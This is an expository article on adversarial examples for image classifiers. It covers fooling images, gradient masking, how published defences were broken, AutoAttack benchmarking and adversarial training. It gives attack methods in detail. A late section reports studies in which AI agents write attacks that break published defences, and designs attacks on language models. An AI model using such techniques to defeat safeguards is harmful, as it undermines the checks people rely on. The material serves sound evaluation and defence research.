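Some of the patterned images showed features of the object they were classified as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had orange on blue. People would not name the object unprompted, but many could see the connection once they knew the label. The evolutionary algorithm only had to find features that separate a class from the other 999, without assembling them into an object. Many images repeated one feature. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence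 often fell slightly, so the repetition had been raising it even though real objects don't look like that.

Nguyen and colleagues made a third set of images by gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and following the gradient until the confidence reached 99.99%. These images were mostly unrecognisable too.

Some patterned images evolved to fool one ImageNet network also fooled others. A second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. Even against the averaged confidences of three different networks, evolution produced images that reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

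### Retraining a network to reject them

One remedy is to add a class for fooling images and retrain the network. On MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 fooling images into an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved new images against that network, added 1,000 of them to the class, and trained another, repeating the process until they had fifteen networks. Evolved images fooled every network. Median confidence in the new fooling images fell to 72.5% on the fourth network but was back at 99.15% on the fifteenth.

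On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images in a new class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, cut median confidence on new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Confidence fell partly because the network had learned to detect the drawing style. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The new fooling images also came from the coordinate method, so the drop is weak evidence of protection against static or against images made by gradient ascent.

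### A linear classifier without a budget

In a linear classifier, each pixel value x_i adds w_i·x_i to the score, whatever the other pixels are, so the highest-scoring image can be calculated exactly. It has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative.

When the search starts from mid-grey and pixels may move freely, every value moves by 0.5 and the score rises by 0.5 × Σ|w_i|. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the score can rise by at most 0.031 × Σ|w_i|. The free search raises it about 16 times as much (127.5/8), whatever the weights are. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where all 3,072 weights had size 0.01, the score rises by 15.4 instead of 0.96. If mid-grey scores 0 and a positive score means "frog", confidence in "frog" reaches 99.99998% in the free search, compared with at most 72% within the budget.

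The highest-scoring picture has only eight colours, because each pixel's red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1. Each value depends only on the sign of its weight, so even one that hardly affects the score is set to 0 or 1. The formula also sets each pixel independently of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are mostly alike. The picture is coloured static when the signs change irregularly from one pixel to the next, but it would be a crude stencil for Tanay and Griffin's classifiers for 3s and 7s, whose weights follow the shapes of the digits.

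A real photograph scores much lower than the static. Suppose the values in a frog photograph lie 0.25 from mid-grey on average, and 60% of them lie on the side that raises the score. The score is then 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 1.5, which is a tenth of the static's score and gives a confidence of 82%.

### The argument and its premises

The same reasoning extends to deep networks, where nobody can write down the best image. It rests on three premises:

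1. Training fixes the classifier's answers on photographs and leaves them open elsewhere.
2. The optimiser may choose any setting of the pixels.
3. Among the settings that score highly for a class, those that depict nothing far outnumber those that depict the class.

If all three hold and nothing steers the search, it will almost certainly end on an image that depicts nothing.

**Answers away from the photographs.** *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a strong version of the premise that training leaves answers open. If almost any input to a network of rectified linear units is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line outwards eventually stays inside one of them.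 Within that piece, every class score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit. If two scores rise by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit, the gap is 2 after 10 units and 10 after 50, which gives confidences of 88% and 99.995%. The only exception is a piece in which two classes have identical slopes, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

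The proof does not apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit, but the construction still works on them. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images. Even on unoptimised smoothed noise, its average confidence was 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on test photographs.

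But training can close much of this gap. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for those images. Before each update, they used projected gradient descent to change each value in the noise by up to 0.3, raising the current network's confidence as far as possible. At test time they attacked noise images in the same way, with more steps. Average confidence on the attacked noise was 100% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 11.2% for the new one, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes. The new network also had a slightly lower error rate on photographs. Training on noise without the attack step left confidence at 98.5%.

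Retraining on MNIST had probably failed because Nguyen and colleagues trained each network on images that had defeated earlier ones. Hein and colleagues instead kept attacking the network they were training. Even so, on a dataset of photographed house numbers, their retrained network was still more than 95% confident on half of the scaled and clipped noise images. So the premise is true of ordinary training, but not of every possible classifier.

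When pixels may change without limit, any image is allowed, but a search visits very few of them. An evolutionary algorithm that mutates each pixel independently could in principle reach any image, yet it failed to find high-confidence images for most ImageNet classes in 20,000 generations. Gradient ascent follows a single path uphill from its starting image. Nguyen and colleagues stopped gradient ascent at 99.99% confidence, so their images may not be the highest-scoring ones possible.

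For the linear classifier, high-scoring static is very rare among all possible images but vastly outnumbers recognisable frogs. With random pixel values, the classifier's score has a standard deviation of 0.16, so only about 4 random images in 10²² score as high as the frog photograph. But there are 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, possible CIFAR-10 images, so more than 10^7,376 of them score that high. If every value in a frog photograph can move by 8 brightness steps either way and the frog stays visible, the photograph accounts for 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, recognisable images. It would take about 10^3,596 such photographs, with no overlap, to fill the high-scoring set.

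*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a small neural network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 97.8% accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues estimated how many of the 256^784 possible images receive each score from this network. Their algorithm, borrowed from physics, moves from image to image and avoids scores it has already visited often, so it also samples images with very rare scores. On a toy version with 5×5 black-and-white images, where they could check all 2^25 cases, the estimate matched the true count almost exactly.

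Most possible images scored around −55, far below the range of −20 to 12 for real digits. Most images that scored within that range were unrecognisable too. Liu and colleagues collected 200 images for each band of scores and found no recognisable digit among the hundreds they inspected. If the samples in a band were independent, zero out of 200 means that recognisable digits very probably make up less than 1.5% of that band.

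The sampling supports the premise better than the exact counts do. Liu and colleagues estimated that images scoring 18 are rarer than those at the peak by a factor of e^5,500. That factor is impossible, because only about e^4,347 images exist. They did not prove that their algorithm converges, and they drew no conclusions about a larger network because the algorithm had not finished on that network.

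Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured the size of high-confidence regions in another way. They chose a target class, took a CIFAR-10 photograph from a different class, and let an optimiser change it only along a few random directions. Fewer than 72 directions, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, were enough to reach 50% confidence in the target class, which implies that the region for each class extends in more than 3,000 dimensions. By contrast, about 98 directions account for 90% of the variation among the photographs of a class.

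A noisy picture of a frog should still count as a frog, so a large region isn't in itself a flaw. Fort and colleagues found that more accurate networks, and those less affected by random noise, generally had higher-dimensional regions. Their measurement shows that the regions have a great deal of room for images unlike the training photographs, but finding out what those images look like requires inspecting them, as Liu and colleagues did.

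The evidence for the third premise is therefore good for small networks and indirect for large ones. Even so, a count predicts where a search ends only if the search is not biased towards some kinds of image. Real searches are biased in this way, and the main reply to the argument depends on that bias.

### Why high confidence does not make an image typical

A softmax confidence measures how likely a class is relative to the other classes, given the image, but not how likely the image is to occur. Suppose that a frog photograph has a 10^−5,000 chance of being a particular image of static, and that a picture of anything else has a 10^−5,004 chance. If frog photographs and other pictures are equally common, the correct confidence in "frog" for that image is 99.99%, even though neither kind of picture would ever produce it in practice.

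Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation of fooling images was that a discriminative model learns only the probability of each label given the image, and may assign a class far more space than the real examples occupy. A generative model also learns how probable the image itself is, so it could in principle reject static as too improbable. They couldn't test this in 2014, because generative models did not yet work well on images as large as ImageNet's. Hein and colleagues later cited findings that such models can also assign high probability to images from outside their training classes.

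Maximising a probability of this kind also has the problem that the most probable case may not be typical either. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in language models in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*. Among 25-token texts, those that a small GPT-2 model rated most probable repeated the same words, the least probable were hard to understand, and readable text lay in between.

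### Restricting the search

The main reply to the argument is that static depends on the search method as well as the classifier, so a different search on the same classifier can produce a very different picture. Olah and colleagues also got noise and fine repeating patterns when they optimised pixels without restriction. They traced part of this to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

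Smoothness penalties were an early restriction. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 is as far from mid-grey as a row with values 0, 0, 1, 1 by every norm, so no budget around grey can separate them, but their total variations are 3 and 1. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports fairly good pictures with this penalty alone, and Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, got clearer ones by combining several restrictions. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect to the penalty, but both also suppress real edges.

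Nguyen and colleagues also tried penalties and blurring. A mild penalty for differing from the average image made the pictures more recognisable and lowered average confidence to 98.6%. Stronger blurring made some pictures clearer still, but for many classes confidence never reached 99%. This fits the premise that recognisable images do not score highest.

Jitter shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each optimisation step, so that only patterns which score well in many positions survive. Moving a fine checkerboard by one pixel inverts it, so the gains from one step cancel those from another, whereas the same shift hardly changes an ear forty pixels wide. Olah and colleagues found that even small random changes help a great deal, especially alongside a smoothness penalty.

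A third approach has the optimiser adjust the strengths of waves instead of individual pixels. An image can be written as a sum of these waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples. In photographs the fine waves are much weaker than the broad ones, and Olah and colleagues rescaled the waves so that all counted equally. If a wave's scale is inversely proportional to its frequency, a ripple 100 times finer changes 10,000 times more slowly in plain gradient ascent, because the scale multiplies both the gradient and the effect of each step on the image.

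This rescaling excludes no image and changes no image's score. It changes only the path the search takes, and therefore which of the many peaks it reaches. This is direct evidence that the number of high-scoring images does not predict what the search will find.

Generator priors restrict the search much more. The optimiser adjusts the inputs of a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, and passes each picture to the classifier. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of these methods, hand-designed penalties match only the local statistics of photographs, while generators give more natural colours and more realistic overall structure. However, it is hard to tell which parts of the picture reflect the classifier and which come from the generator. The most restrictive option is to choose the highest-scoring photograph in a dataset,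 which will look real whatever the classifier has learned.

*"I know it when I see it"* (2017), an essay on interpreting such pictures, objects that even the milder restrictions build in people's sense of what looks natural. The objection is fair if someone presents the picture as the image the classifier scores highest. But a smoothness rule contains no information about dogs, so if a dog appears, its shape must come from the classifier.

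### Direct Ascent Synthesis

The strongest evidence for this reply comes from *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), which used CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns the picture and the caption into a list of 512 numbers each, and scores the match by how closely the two lists point in the same direction. CLIP is not a generative model, and Fort and Whitaker did not train it further.

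They wrote the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Here P_r is a picture of r×r pixels, with r running from 1 to 224, and "resize" enlarges it to 224×224. The tanh keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The optimiser adjusts all the P_r at once. At each of 100 steps, it averages the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image, each copy with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels.

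The 224×224 layer alone could express any image, so the other layers don't limit which images are possible. They change how fast different patterns grow. A single value in the 1×1 layer sets one colour's level across the whole picture, so its slope is the sum of 50,176 pixel slopes. These add up to a large push if they agree, but mostly cancel if their directions are random. Broad shapes therefore form faster than static. This probably explains much of why the method works, though Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory.

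Optimising the pixels directly gave the usual noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers as well produced recognisable scenes, including volcanic eruptions in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night. Detail also fell off at finer scales as it does in photographs, with power inversely proportional to the square of the frequency.

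These results show that a network can contain detailed information about how things look even when plain optimisation on it produces static. The layers contain no information about volcanoes, so the volcano's appearance must come from CLIP. Fooling images are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned only superficial cues.

CLIP gives a high score to a picture that spells out the caption in letters, so Fort and Whitaker added a negative weight on the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Quality varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP models gave much worse pictures for no obvious reason. Although the method can produce recognisable images from CLIP, the model is not robust, and small targeted changes to pixels still cause it to misclassify photographs. Classifiers trained to withstand such changes can yield recognisable images while relying much less on how the search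 is designed.

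## Why many defences failed and how defences are tested now

A defence can raise measured robust accuracy by making the classifier label more of the images within the budget correctly. It can also do so by disrupting the gradients that attacks follow, which makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing any of them. Researchers call this second effect gradient masking, and it explains many of the best-known failures.

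Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a simple example. Suppose a defender rounds an ordinary classifier's class scores to, say, the nearest millionth. Almost every prediction stays the same, so nearly every image that fooled the original classifier still fools the rounded one. But the rounded scores change in steps, so their slope is zero except at the jumps. PGD therefore has no direction to follow, and a test that relies on it will show high robust accuracy. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the classifier's scores on two slightly different images.

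A defence makes a classifier more robust by increasing the distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. Gradient masking makes some searches for such images fail without changing that distance.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2016. They trained a network whose softmax divides every score by a number T, called the temperature, before computing the confidences. They then trained a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first network's confidences instead of the plain labels. They used the second network to classify new images, with T set back to 1.

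The division by T makes the network learn much larger scores. Suppose T is 100 and the divided scores for a frog picture are 4 for frog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. The undivided scores are then 400, 200 and 100. With T back at 1, the confidence in "cat" is about e^−200, or 10^−87. This rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the confidence in "frog" becomes exactly 1.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class score is the confidence in that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. Here all three slopes are zero, so the input gradient is also zero. Dividing the scores by 100 changes the slopes to −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. The highest score is still the highest, so the classifier gives the same answers.

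In 2016, Carlini and Wagner used this correction to defeat distilled networks. Another attack they published around the same time, which compares the raw scores before the softmax, also defeated these networks.

A 2020 defence that replaced the usual training loss had the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the network's highest class score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. When they divided the scores by a constant, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%, which should not happen if the gradients are sound. The network has a fixed point for each class and chooses the class whose point is closest to its output. When they attacked those distances directly, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

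### Detectors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and got past all of them. A detector usually looks for a distinctive trait of the adversarial examples that existing attacks produce, and an attacker who knows the trait can avoid it.

Tramèr and colleagues trace such peculiarities to what each attack optimises. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, so it produces images that the classifier labels with unusual confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise often changes the answer back. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the gaps between class scores change, which exposes both kinds of image. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4%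 of attacks on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to alter an image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The altered image's confidence and position near the boundary were then normal. The detector caught 17% of these images. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none, even though it mistakenly rejects some unaltered photographs.

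### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, the name Athalye and colleagues gave to gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets that the inventors had set. These are some of the results:

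| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches or after dropping pixels | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

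Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually have no effect on the code, so the slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real defence to get the classifier's answer, but replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when they computed slopes backwards. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Its slopes are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. If a defence cleans an image and returns nearly the same image, the attacker can compute the slopes as if the cleaning step did nothing.

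Random resizing and padding hinders attacks in a different way, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use for the next. The defence's inventors had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Their attack made the classifier output the chosen target class for every image, even when they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

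Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation. If a defence passes the image through 50 stages and each one halves the gradient, only about 10^−15 of the gradient remains. The attacker can approximate the long computation with BPDA, or search only among images that the computation leaves unchanged.

Some results are hard to interpret, such as those for Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the digits that the network can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these digits unchanged, so its accuracy on them would be 0%. The real version finds the closest digit only approximately, which disrupted the attack and kept accuracy at 55%.

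The other two of the nine defences withstood the tests. Both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from perturbed images generated during training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to about 8/255, and a variant kept 15% at half that limit.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

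- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps. With useful gradients, recomputing the direction at each step should help.
- An attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access. Adversarial examples computed on another model cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, whereas its inventors' own gradient attack had left it at 80%.
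- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed much more often.

The test with a very large budget is useful because the highest possible accuracy is known in advance. Tramèr and colleagues studied one defence that combines many networks using error-correcting codes. Its inventors had reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can get more than a tenth of the test images right. At least about 30 of the reported percentage points therefore came from failures of the attack. The inventors had concluded that the attack worked, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

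Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a series of exponentials and logarithms in the code, which made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed these and attacked the raw scores, accuracy at a pixel limit of about 8/255 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Trying each of the nine wrong classes as a target, from five random starts, lowered accuracy to below 5%.

Another defence compresses MNIST digits to remove the effect of changing a few pixels. Its reported accuracy against changes to 55 pixels was over 75%. That was implausible for such a large budget, because changing 25 pixels is already enough to make people read some digits differently. An attack on the whole defence, including the compression, needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

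A defence may show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside a network. They objected that researchers had begun to treat passing the checklist as proof of robustness, although the five signs do not cover every case of masking.

### When inventors attack their own defences

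An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows everything about it that the threat model allows. Almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and circumvented every one with existing techniques. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for the rest.

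| Defence | How it works | Earlier accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Diverse ensemble | Averages networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
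| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs them | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | As above | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate robust detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The attack on the diverse ensemble shows how much measured accuracy depends on routine attack settings. The original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeated attempts lowered it to 0%. The original evaluation had included several attacks, but many were closely related to PGD and likely to fail together.

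The Mixup inference paper tested its defence by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting perturbations. Each run used unreliable gradients, so averaging the results helped little. Tramèr and colleagues included the defence's image blending in the attack and averaged the gradients within each step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying network achieves without the defence.

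An attack can also optimise the wrong quantity. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The attack in the original evaluation raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but the correct class's score could rise just as much, leaving the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the scores of all the other classes, and repeated this for each wrong class.

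The k-winners-take-all defence was designed to make gradients useless. A tiny change to the image alters which signals each layer passes on, so the loss jumps erratically. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack.

Combining a masking defence with adversarial training often gave worse results than adversarial training alone. On the same network design, adversarial training alone gave over 40%, compared with 32% when combined with ME-Net. Thermometer encoding reduced robustness in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. If masked gradients prevent that attack from finding the worst perturbations, the network never learns to withstand them.

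Few of these failures required a clever attack. Most came from original tests that used too few attack steps or unsuitable losses, or that did not check the gradients. Some defences still worked in part. Asymmetrical adversarial training kept 37% accuracy under attack, and doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts lowered this by only about one more percentage point.

### AutoAttack and its blind spots

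Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers could test defences in the same way without choosing settings themselves. It runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, raises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with the difference of logits ratio takes the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 2 and 1 the ratio is 2/3, and it is still 2/3 for 400, 200 and 100. The oversized scores that defeated attacks on distilled networks therefore have no effect on it.
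- Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, treating the class boundary as flat near the current image.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the classifier's scores, so it does not need gradients.

The *RobustBench* benchmark ranks classifiers using AutoAttack. Its rules generally exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, give random answers or run an optimisation loop to classify an image. These three exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues described. The online table also lists each classifier's lowest accuracy under any known attack, and flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

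In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 table for changes of up to 8/255 listed 98 defences. AutoAttack had reduced four published defences to between 0% and 1.35%, so it catches many failures without any tailoring. For four others, a further attack lowered the AutoAttack figure by more than one percentage point:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Best known attack on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
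| MeanSparse, first version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | not applicable |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Under AutoAttack, the first version appeared to gain 1.57 percentage points over the original model, which leads the table. When evaluators used BPDA to get usable gradients through the added operation, the first version scored 0.61 points below the original. The second version and Stable Neural ODE also scored below the models they were built on. For Stable Neural ODE, the evaluators computed adversarial examples on the original model and tried them on the modified one. For k-winners-take-all, they mainly repeated Square Attack from 30 random starts.

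For the other 94 defences the two figures differ by less than half a point. This is encouraging, but there may be stronger attacks that nobody has tried. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences that AutoAttack had only partially broken, and they point out that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors. They also argue that no fixed test is sufficient, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust.

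Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. It did well against AutoAttack, and optimising an image for a target class produced changes that resembled that class, which researchers often take as a sign of robustness. Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr found that the random noise and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard adaptive attack techniques removed most of the reported robustness, so changes that resemble the target class do not prove that a classifier withstands small perturbations.

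### One budget is one point on a curve

Even a perfect attack at a budget of 8/255 would not measure robust accuracy at 4/255 or 16/255. Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation for each image give robust accuracy at every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used seven such attacks to compare 20 robust models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each.

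To see how much the choice of budget matters, they also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. Under L2 limits on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models changed rank by at least five places across those budgets. Under L∞ limits on ImageNet, all ten models changed rank by at least two places.

These ten budgets include some below the standard one, where some reordering is expected because the ranking becomes a ranking by clean accuracy as the budget approaches zero. Scionis and colleagues show just two pairs of models that change order only at budgets above the standard one. In the first pair, tested on CIFAR-10 under L2, a model trained against L∞ perturbations has 70.3% robust accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5 and a model trained against three norms at once has 58.9%, but the second model is ahead at larger budgets. The other pair is the only such case they observed under L∞. The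 objection to a single budget is therefore sound, but there is less evidence that the standard L∞ ranking reverses at larger budgets.

The choice of norm had a larger effect. Scionis and colleagues scored each model by the area under its curve, relative to a composite that uses the most robust model for each image. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L∞ ranked between 13th and 16th out of 20 under the other three norms.

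At the standard L2 budgets, the largest combination of the new attacks was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models. It lowered the robust accuracy of one ImageNet model from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 models, and the differences were mostly small. All seven attacks rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that they do not give faithful results for defences that mask gradients. A full curve for such a defence would be wrong at every budget.

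### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason fixed tests are popular. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of defences from published research code and added 24 from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. An attack succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

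The agent had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then build an iterative attack. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. The March 2025 preprint reports in one place that it also broke nine of the 51 research implementations, and in another that it broke six. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke only 13 of the exercises but 11 of the research implementations.

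Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and got the single gradient step to work on 13. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions, the agent never found the right correction. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

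Results improved within months. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research implementations. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Agents can probably do better now, since these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models, but the paper did not test the agents on image defences.

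Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their argument is convincing for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks against every defence, but weaker for an agent that can read a defence's code, notice a misleading gradient and write a new attack.

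## How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images altered to produce a large loss at its current stage of training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a single-step version in 2014. The version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 is one of the few early defences that later attacks did not break.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

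min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over images. The inner maximisation is an attack that changes the image to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, now held fixed.

Suppose one setting of the weights gives an image a loss of 0.1 when unaltered and 3.0 under the worst allowed perturbation, and another gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first setting because it minimises the loss on the unaltered image, but adversarial training minimises the worst loss and so favours the second. The adversarial objective has no separate term for unaltered images and doesn't strictly need one. A perturbation of zero is always allowed, so the loss on the original image can never exceed the worst loss.

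A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means the classifier has more than 50% confidence in the correct class. If the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations of an image is below 0.69, none of them can cause an error. But PGD may miss the true maximum, so a low training loss suggests robustness without proving it.

### One training step on one image

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use a common set-up for CIFAR-10, with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. For a photograph of a frog, one training step goes like this:

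1. Run the ten PGD steps from a random start, with the weights fixed, to get an altered image.
2. Run the altered image through the network, compute the slope of the loss for each weight, and shift the weights slightly to lower the loss.
3. Discard the altered image.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With ten PGD steps, that makes eleven passes of each kind, compared with one in ordinary training. In practice, the program processes a batch of images at a time, often 128, and averages their gradients.

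Suppose the unaltered photograph scores 4 for frog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck, which gives a loss of 0.17. The attack changes the scores to 1, 3 and 1, so confidence in "frog" falls from 84% to 11% and the loss rises to 2.24. The slope of the loss with respect to the frog score is −0.16 on the original and −0.89 on the altered image, so training on the altered image pushes the frog score up more than five times as hard. The weights will have changed by the next time the program reaches this photograph, so it computes a new perturbation.

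### Why training may treat the perturbation as fixed

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is the worst, but the weight update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies doing so if the loss varies smoothly with the weights and only one perturbation maximises the loss. The slope of the worst-case loss then equals the slope of the ordinary loss at that perturbation.

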